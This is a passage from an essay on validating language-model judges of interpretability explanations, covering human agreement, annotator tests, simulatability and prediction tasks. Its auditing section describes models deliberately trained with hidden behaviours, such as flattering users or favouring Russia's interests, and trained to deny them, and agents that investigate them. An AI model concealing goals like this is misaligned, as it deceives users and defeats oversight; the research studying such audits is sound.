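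With summaries, the judge's ratings and people's ratings are about equally spread out, so a difference in scale doesn't explain why the judge gives the feature-based models an average lead almost 40 points larger than people do. A preference for phrases over word lists doesn't explain it either, because summaries present both sides as short phrases. The judge may prefer more general wording, or it may value the feature-based models' themes more than people do. The judge and people chose different winners in only one of the 12 matched pairs, BERTopic on poems with summaries, where the judge favoured the feature-based version by 68 points and people favoured the word-based version by 42.

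The table of human ratings has no intervals, so these averages can't establish whether the judge agrees with people on top features or disagrees with them on summaries. By the approximations above, the difference between the judge's average lead and the human average lead has a standard error of at least 15 points. With top features, the judge could therefore favour feature-based models anywhere from about 31 points less to 26 points more than people do. With summaries, the interval for the difference runs from about 10 to 67 points, but it could include zero after allowing for participants' individual tastes.

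### Planning a validation study

The readers should resemble the people who will use the explanations. For example, a study of topics for legislative researchers needs people who can read a bill. Readers should see the same renderings and criterion as the judge, in random order and without system names. The evaluator should report the readers' expertise, training and instructions.

The sample needs both pairs written in the same format and pairs written in different formats. Suppose the judge agrees with readers on about 70% of pairs. With 100 pairs of each kind, the difference between the two agreement rates has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Halving that margin takes 400 pairs of each kind.

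Agreement between readers is the benchmark for a judge's agreement with them. If two readers agree on 70% of pairs, a judge that agrees with them on 68% is doing about as well as another reader would. A judge can exceed this benchmark because individual readers' verdicts are noisy. If each reader independently gives the majority view 80% of the time, two readers agree on 68% of pairs, but a judge that always gives the majority view agrees with each reader on 80%.

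When readers disagree, either the question is unclear or the explanations are hard to separate. Including a few easy items helps show which. In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers to infer a topic's category from its keywords and some documents, then rate how well other documents fit that category. Their pilot study included clusters built from Wikipedia's own categories. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 at chance level, 1 when everyone agrees), was 0.80 for these clusters, between 0.55 and 0.71 for three topic models on Wikipedia articles, and between 0.31 and 0.37 on congressional bills. The crowdworkers evidently understood the task, so the lower figures on Wikipedia probably reflect less coherent topics. The bills are also harder for lay readers.

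The evaluator should then report agreement separately for each kind of pair, as in this invented example.

| Pairs compared | Two readers agree | Judge and reader agree |
|---|---|---|
| Two keyword lists | 72% | 71% |
| Two sets of feature labels | 74% | 72% |
| A keyword list and a set of labels | 70% | 58% |

Overall, the judge agrees with readers on 67% of pairs, close to the 72% agreement between two readers. The problem is confined to the last row, where the judge and readers disagree on 42 of every 100 pairs. If the judge chose labels in about half of those disagreements, the cause is mostly noise, but if it chose labels in 36 and keywords in 6, the cause is a format bias. With that bias, if readers choose labels 50% of the time, the judge chooses them 80% of the time. Labels then get a lead of 241 Elo points from the judge and no lead from readers.

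### The alternative annotator test

Agreement rates don't say when a judge is good enough to replace a reader. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a decision rule. It needs at least three readers who have labelled the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. For pairwise verdicts, it works as follows:

1. Leave out one reader. On each pair of explanations, count how many of the remaining readers agree with the judge and how many agree with the reader left out.
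2. Calculate ρ_judge, the share of pairs on which the judge does at least as well as that reader, and ρ_reader, the share on which the reader does at least as well as the judge.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ_judge is greater than ρ_reader − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every reader and correct the results for multiple testing. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the readers.

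Suppose that with one reader left out, the judge does better than that reader on 15 of 100 pairs, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. Then ρ_judge is 0.80, ρ_reader is 0.85, and their difference has a standard error of 0.059. If ε is 0.2, t is (0.05 − 0.2)/0.059 = −2.5 and the p-value is about 0.007, so the judge beats this reader. If ε is 0.1, t is only −0.8, so the judge does not.

The choice of ε can therefore decide the outcome. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because experts cost more. In their experiments, nearly every model passed with ε above 0.3 and nearly every model failed with ε below 0.05. An evaluator should choose the value before seeing the verdicts.

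Their closest case to a pairwise judge of explanations is MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot conversations. None of the six models passed the test with a plain prompt. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68% of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other on 66%, so it would have looked as good as a person if judged by ordinary agreement rates. But the models are old, and the test had limited power because each pair had only about two expert labels.

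Running the test on same-format and different-format pairs together can hide a format bias, just as a correlation can. It is safer to test each group separately and correct for multiple testing, as Calderon and colleagues recommend for a judge that will be used in several domains.

The test doesn't suit a study like topic judge's, in which each person completes only 10 tasks. One workaround is to combine several people into a pseudo-annotator. Hoyle and colleagues did this with crowdworkers who had each rated seven documents, which gave each pseudo-annotator 168 ratings. The stronger models were good substitutes for a crowdworker on single documents but did worse on whole topics. Calderon and colleagues regard pooling as second best because mixing people adds variance and can make a good judge fail the test.

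Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, offer a version that ignores who gave each label. It repeatedly resamples the items and draws three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three with the judge's and measures how much agreement changes. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples,

R_mixed − R_human + 0.1 × (1 − R_human) > 0

where R is the agreement within a panel, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. If the human panel's alpha is 0.40, the allowance is 0.06, so adding the judge may lower alpha to just above 0.34. About 100 items are often enough, although tasks with only two possible answers need more. At least three people must have compared the same two explanations of the same document.

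Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With the best prompt for each, models passed in 95 of 201 combinations, or 47%. The researchers recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because the allowance grows as people disagree more. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once agreement fell below 0.1. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of their datasets where people choose between generated outputs. An evaluator who finds agreement this low on explanations should revise the question or the choice of readers before testing a judge.

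### Circuits need specialist readers

Lay readers can't tell whether an attention head does what a description claims, so they could agree with a judge because both chose the same convincing but false description.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoid this problem by using circuits whose workings are known. Their benchmark contains 84 small transformers that other researchers trained to implement specific programs, so each component has a documented role. An AI agent examines a circuit, runs experiments on its components, and describes each component and the overall task. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the descriptions against the documented answers. Khan, Kohli and colleagues keep the lower grade because they consider crediting a false claim about a mechanism worse than undervaluing an incomplete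 one.

To check the grades, two people scored the output of four versions of the agent on 10 tasks, without knowing which version wrote what. The tasks had 17 components in total, which gave 68 component-level items. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond chance and has a maximum of 1.

| Descriptions graded | Two people | Model judges and people |
|---|---|---|
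| Components | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Overall task | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The model judges come fairly close to the human ceiling, but the sample is small, and its 68 items describe only 17 components. The graders also had the answer key, and checking a description against a key is much easier than deciding unaided which of two circuit explanations is better. The result supports using model judges to grade circuit descriptions when the answer is known, but provides little evidence about how well they make pairwise judgments without a key.

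Circuits in ordinary language models have no such key. Published expert explanations can substitute, but Khan and colleagues note that a model may have memorized them. A validation study for circuits therefore needs specialists who can inspect the results of interventions, along with some circuits built to have known roles. If only one specialist is available, a variant of the alternative annotator test treats that person's verdicts as correct and measures whether the judge matches them better than less expert readers do.

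### Should human preference be the standard?

The history of topic coherence is a good argument for checking automated measures against people, because without human data nobody could have told a useless measure from a moderately useful one. Researchers ranked topic models by NPMI for years, although Hoyle and colleagues found in 2021 that automated coherence scores exaggerate differences between topics compared with human ratings. The 2025 study tested NPMI again. It ranked topics by how well a model's assignment of documents matched people's ratings, then compared this ranking with NPMI's. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, was between −0.18 and 0.01 in the four tests, so NPMI did not help predict which topics worked for people. Using GPT-4o mini's ratings in place of people's gave correlations of 0.22 to 0.31, within the range for a single person compared with the rest (0.09 to 0.41).

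However, these people were applying a category to documents, which is closer to what a researcher does with a topic model than stating a preference is. Asking people which explanation they prefer is easier, but the answers are harder to interpret.

Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, call human preferences between explanations opaque and coarse. They studied the reasoning in chatbot answers that people had already voted on, mostly answers to mathematical and logical questions. The researchers and three language models scored this reasoning on 12 attributes. The researchers then used a statistical model to predict the votes from these scores. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were the best predictors overall. Faithfulness was among the top five in only one of eight analyses.

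The importance of plausibility is concerning because the paper defines plausibility as sounding right "regardless of truth". If people reward explanations for sounding right, a judge that matches them perfectly will do the same. Comparing their choices can't expose a bias that the judge and people share, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that this limits every test that relies on human labels.

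The evidence that plausibility drives votes is inconclusive. Correct reasoning usually sounds plausible too, so the two scores are hard to separate, and plausibility could predict votes without causing them. The human scores came from three of the researchers, who recommend repeating the work with a larger and more diverse group. Faithfulness may also have ranked low because voters can't see what a model computes, not because they don't care about it.

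Human preference still seems the right standard for clarity, and for fit when the readers have read the document, but not for faithfulness. Asking readers about one quality at a time makes their answers easier to use. Li and colleagues computed a separate Elo rating for each attribute. They found that GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4 on arithmetic accuracy and self-consistency in one of their two datasets, and that Claude-v1 was near the top overall but did poorly on avoiding repetition. An evaluator of explanations could likewise ask readers and the judge about fit and clarity separately, and check whether they agree on each.

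## Checking ratings against prediction and practical tasks

People can prefer an explanation that doesn't help them do anything. A more direct check is to give a reader (a person or a language model) an explanation, set a task that a good explanation should make easier, and count the successes. If the same reader picks the right document on 62% of trials with keyword lists and 55% with feature labels, we can compare the two success rates without converting either format into the other.

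Readers can often do part of the task unaided, so the evaluator also needs trials without an explanation. The uplift is the success rate with an explanation minus the success rate without one. If a reader correctly predicts 70% of a model's answers unaided and 76% after seeing circuits, the uplift from the circuits is 6 percentage points.

### Four tasks and the formats they favour

| Task | What the reader has to do | Format it favours |
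|---|---|---|
| Document identification | Pick the explained document from a set that includes distractors | Keyword lists, especially with distinctive words |
| Simulatability | Predict the model's output on new inputs | Feature labels and circuits, if what they describe recurs on the new inputs |
| Intervention prediction | Predict how the output changes when someone edits the prompt or the model's internals | Circuits |
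| Auditing | Find a fault that researchers planted in the model | Feature labels, if the fault activates unusual features |

Success in document identification depends on how many documents an explanation fits. Suppose that it fits a share p of the collection, and that the reader checks every document correctly and guesses among those that fit. With three random distractors, the expected success rate is

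[1 − (1 − p)⁴] / 4p

A reader can be asked to pick the document an explanation describes from a set of four, where the other three are drawn at random. The expected success rate is 98% for an explanation that fits one document in 64, 68% for one that fits a quarter of the collection, and 25%, the same as guessing, for one that fits everything. Abstract explanations, which a pairwise judge may reward, therefore do worse on this task. The choice of distractors matters just as much, because it determines how many of them the explanation also fits. A keyword list may also let the reader succeed just by matching words. Running a simple program that counts shared words shows what success rate word matching alone can achieve.

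Simulatability must be tested on new inputs, because an explanation of the answer "Austin" will probably mention Austin and give the answer away. The Dallas circuit might help a reader predict the model's output for a question about Houston, but not for one about a poem. A topic model's keyword list doesn't help with this kind of prediction, so the equivalent task for keywords is to predict which new documents the topic model will assign to the topic.

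For intervention prediction, the evaluator could ask what Claude 3.5 Haiku answers when researchers replace its "Texas" features with "California" ones. A reader could guess "Sacramento" without seeing the circuit, so this question needs the unaided baseline. Including interventions that have little effect would keep a reader who always predicts a change from scoring well.

### Replacing human simulators with a model

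*Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation* (Urban, 2026) traces simulatability tests back to studies with people. In Hase and Bansal's 2020 design, participants predicted a model's outputs from the inputs alone, studied explanations of its behaviour on other examples, and then predicted the same outputs again. Most of the explanation methods did not clearly improve participants' predictions.

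Human studies are slow and expensive, so Pruthi and colleagues (2022) trained small "student" models to imitate a larger one, with and without explanations. With this design, it is unclear whether a gain comes from the explanation or from the student's ability to learn. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 came close to human simulators on classification tasks. But Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o classified irises equally accurately with and without an explanation.

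Urban tried a harder task. The reader was Selene Mini, an 8-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. It received a BBC news article and five one-sentence summaries, and had to pick the one written by DistilBART, a small summarization model. The other four were a summary by Llama 3 8B, one by Flan-T5, a human-written summary of the same article, and a human-written summary of a different article.

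Before each choice, the judge saw three other articles with DistilBART's summaries. In the explanation conditions, these examples also listed the sentences or phrases that had most influenced the summary. Urban found these passages by deleting parts of the article and measuring how much less likely DistilBART became to write the same summary. The table gives the results for 200 articles, averaged over three runs. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

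| Explanation | Chose DistilBART (correct) | Chose Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Top sentence | 5.8% | 83.3% |
| Top two sentences | 6.8% | 82.5% |
| Top phrase | 4.2% | 82.0% |
| Top two phrases | 4.5% | 82.8% |

A score this far below guessing means the judge was choosing on some other basis, and Urban concludes that it picked the most fluent and detailed summary. Selene Mini is itself built on a Llama model, so Urban tested whether it was favouring the Llama 3 summary for that reason by removing that summary on a separate set of 100 articles. The judge then chose the human-written summary most often. It picked DistilBART 32.2% of the time without explanations and 34.6% with the top two sentences, a difference within the variation between runs.

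Reducing the choice to two summaries didn't help much either. Without explanations, DistilBART's summary beat Llama 3's on 17 of 200 articles, and with explanations it did so on 24.

The explanations were also poorly suited to the task. They showed which parts of an article DistilBART had used, but in Urban's examples several candidate summaries drew on the same opening sentences. Some highlighted phrases appeared almost word for word in Llama 3's summary, while DistilBART had paraphrased them, so the explanation pointed towards the wrong candidate. The judge needed a description of DistilBART's style to recognize it.

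These results are weak evidence against the explanations, because the reader could not do the task in the first place. Selene Mini is small, and Urban ran it in a compressed form to save memory. The study is better evidence that a judge can keep favoring the same summaries when asked which one a particular model wrote instead of which is better. Before comparing explanations, an evaluator should check that the reader can at least match chance without them, and choose distractors of similar quality.

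### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used much stronger readers and behaviour that nobody had planted. They sampled 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged unexpected behaviours and edited the prompts to find their causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. When Claude renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

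Each edit became a claim that it would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers kept true claims where the change was at least 50 points and false claims where it was at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition it saw only the conversation. In the others it could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations:

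- feature labels from a sparse autoencoder
- a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a free-form description of an activation
- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations.

None of the tools helped the reader tell true claims from false ones. The researchers measured this by AUROC, the chance that the reader gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed AUROC by −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and every 95% interval included zero. Results were similar for a second target model, and with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as readers. An overnight search by Claude Fable 5 found no better prompts or settings.

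The tools' outputs affected the readers' predictions, correcting some and making others worse, but the two effects cancelled out. The outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Outputs from the natural-language autoencoder stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit had changed the behaviour.

The edges of a circuit are meant to supply that link, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test circuits. They also did not allow interventions, because a reader who can edit the prompt or the activations can run the experiment instead of predicting its result. Their result is therefore evidence against feature labels as an aid to predicting edits, but it does not show whether circuits would help.

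### Auditing models with planted faults

In an auditing game, investigators look for a fault that someone else has planted in a model. Three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective in a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues. People can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so recent studies use AI agents as investigators.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained further not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model. It can always chat with the model and usually has one additional tool. It then makes ten guesses, and a language model decides whether any matches the planted behaviour. The researchers ran every tool 16 times on every model.

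| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools collect more of the model's behaviour and don't explain its internals. Feature labels helped little overall, but they made a large difference in one case that the researchers highlight, where the planted behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with feature labels about AI governance and criticism of government. It found it in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the helper-assisted tools. An evaluator who had compared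 feature labels only with chat would have overrated them.

The results also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more effectively not to confess, the same tools lowered it by almost 4 percentage points.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool provides good evidence but does not help the investigator. Agents given the plain text-completion tool did not use it at all in two thirds of their runs. Agents given Petri's reports spent time on false leads from those reports and asked the model fewer questions of their own. When investigating a model that cheats on programming tests, agents had feature labels about input and output formats in competitive programming but kept asking general questions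 about puzzles and code.

The researchers found the gap by comparing these runs with simpler tests, in which a model reads a tool's output once and guesses the behaviour. A pairwise judge also reads each explanation only once, so a high rating is poor evidence that an investigator will know how to use the explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues found that feature labels and activation oracles helped with some planted faults but not with the natural behaviours they studied. They suggest that planted faults are easier to spot because they activate concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. The causes of natural behaviour are often ordinary parts of the prompt, such as parameter names. Auditing games may therefore overstate how useful an explanation is on models without planted faults. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also describes making such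 tools clearly useful to agents as an open problem.

### Topic judge's steering tests

Zheng and colleagues tested whether their feature-based topics can control what a language model writes. They turn each topic into a steering vector, a single direction in the model's activation space:

s = Σ βᵢwᵢ / ‖Σ βᵢwᵢ‖

Here βᵢ is the weight of feature i in the topic and wᵢ is the feature's direction. While the model writes, the researchers remove the part of its activations that lies along s and add λs, where λ sets the strength. When steered toward a sports topic and given the opening "A text about", the model wrote about the history of a place at λ = 10 and about college basketball at λ = 50.

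For each topic, they generated several texts at different steering strengths and the same number without steering. GPT-4o mini then picked the text that best matched a summary of the topic. Steering won if GPT-4o mini picked any of the steered texts, so it would win half the time if it had no effect. For feature-based LDA, steering's win rate ranged from 84.4% on the Reddit comments to 98.9% on the congressional bills.

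This design favours steering somewhat, because only one of the strengths has to work. Strengths of 30 or more accounted for 80% of the wins, and at those strengths the writing becomes less natural. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the original model, rose from about 6.2 without steering to between 7.5 and 8.9 at λ = 30 and between 11.0 and 20.1 at λ = 50. Zheng and colleagues say that steering preserves fluency, which is fair at low strengths but doubtful at 50.

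In another of their tests, which doesn't need a judge, documents on the topic became more probable relative to other documents as the steering strength rose. This is good evidence that the topics correspond to something the model uses in writing. The effect was largest when the vector included all of the topic's features instead of the top one, five or ten, so the ten labels shown to a pairwise judge leave out part of what the vector does.

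Neither test can be used to rank the formats. Words have no directions in the model's activation space, so a keyword list provides no steering vector and can't be included. The win rates also depend on a model judge's assessment of the texts. To include keyword lists, an evaluator could give a model either kind of explanation as a writing prompt and check whether the output resembles the topic's documents. This would test the descriptions but not the steering vectors.

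### Ratings and accuracy on questions with known answers

Ratings can match task success well when the task is answering questions. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) converted five benchmarks into free-form questions and ranked 10 to 27 language models on each. A judge without the answer key compared the models' answers in pairs, and a Bradley-Terry fit to these comparisons produced the ratings.

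With the small model gpt-oss-20b as judge, the ratings put only 6% to 9% of model pairs in a different order from accuracy on four of the benchmarks. The figure was 20% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but the judge could answer only 4.9% of these questions itself. When it marked single SimpleQA answers as right or wrong instead, 38% of pairs were out of order. Two other weak judges did much worse with pairwise comparisons on SimpleQA, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of only 0.16 and 0.24.

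In almost 58% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide the verdict. Ratings based only on these pairs still had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy, compared with 0.80 for all pairs. One reason is that some models continue after their final answer and repeat themselves. Less accurate models do this more often, so a judge that penalises repetition tends to favour the more accurate model.

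To test whether repetition causes the preference, Remeli and Hardt added it to answers that had none. The judge, o3, originally chose answer A in 65% of 500 pairs. This share fell to 29% when they added repetition to A and rose to 81% when they added it to B. They found no clear effect among 108 pairs in which exactly one answer was right, but that sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

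There are several reasons not to expect the same agreement for explanations. One is that a judge can often work out which of two answers is right but not which of two explanations is faithful, as with the Dallas prompt. In many comparisons between explanations, the judge therefore has to rely on appearance, as it does when both answers are right.

Appearance was informative on the benchmarks because weaker models also wrote worse-looking answers. An explanation's appearance depends largely on its format and on the model that writes the labels or summaries, so if one model writes all the labels, a false label can be as fluent as a true one. The benchmark answers were also all ordinary text, so a preference for one explanation format could not distort the ranking.

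Remeli and Hardt limit their conclusion to questions with known answers. An evaluator could repeat their design on circuits built to have known roles, like those in Khan and colleagues' benchmark, and check whether more accurate descriptions get higher ratings.

### How many trials a comparison needs

A task comparison needs many trials, because each one yields only a success or a failure. Suppose that the reader succeeds on 62% of 200 trials with keyword lists and on 55% of 200 trials with feature labels. The standard error of the difference is

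√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200) = 0.049

The 7-point gap is therefore only 1.4 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from about −3 to +17 points. If the true gap is 7 points, an experiment of this size has about a 30% chance of finding it significant. For an 80% chance, the number of trials per system is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.07² ≈ 770

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to 80% power. Each trial should use a different document.

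Testing both systems on the same documents, with the same distractors, can reduce the number. Suppose that only the keywords lead to success on 20% of documents and only the labels on 13%, while on the rest both succeed or both fail. The gap is still 7 points, but now

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 + 0.13 − 0.07²) / 0.07² ≈ 520 documents

A model reader can take both versions of a trial because it keeps no memory between calls. A person would remember the document, so each participant should see only one version.

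### When the ratings and the task disagree

Suppose that the gap holds up in a larger experiment, but the pairwise judge prefers the labels on 70% of documents, a lead of 147 Elo points. These results may be compatible. If the judge was asked which explanation better conveys a document's general meaning, labels could convey a poem's mood better while keywords better distinguish it from other documents. The choice between them would depend on what the explanations are for. If the judge was asked which explanation better helps a reader find the document, it is wrong about what helps this reader.

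Comparing the judge's verdicts with task results document by document shows whether the verdicts are related to usefulness at all. The table gives two invented outcomes for 1,000 documents. The task succeeded only with labels for 130 of them and only with keywords for 200.

| Judge | Prefers labels where only labels worked | Prefers labels where only keywords worked |
|---|---|---|
| Notices usefulness but leans towards labels | 80% | 60% |
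| Doesn't notice usefulness | 70% | 70% |

Both judges could give the labels the same rating. With the 80% and 60% results, the verdicts contain some information about usefulness, and a narrower criterion or a correction for format might make that information easier to detect. No adjustment to the ratings will make them predict success on this task if both columns show 70%, because the verdicts then contain no information about usefulness.

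The task result can also be misleading. If the reader succeeds on 97% of trials with either system, the task is too easy to distinguish them. If neither system beats the baseline without explanations, either the explanations are unhelpful or the reader can't use them, and a different reader may get a different result. For example, when Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak readers predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific predictions were often wrong.
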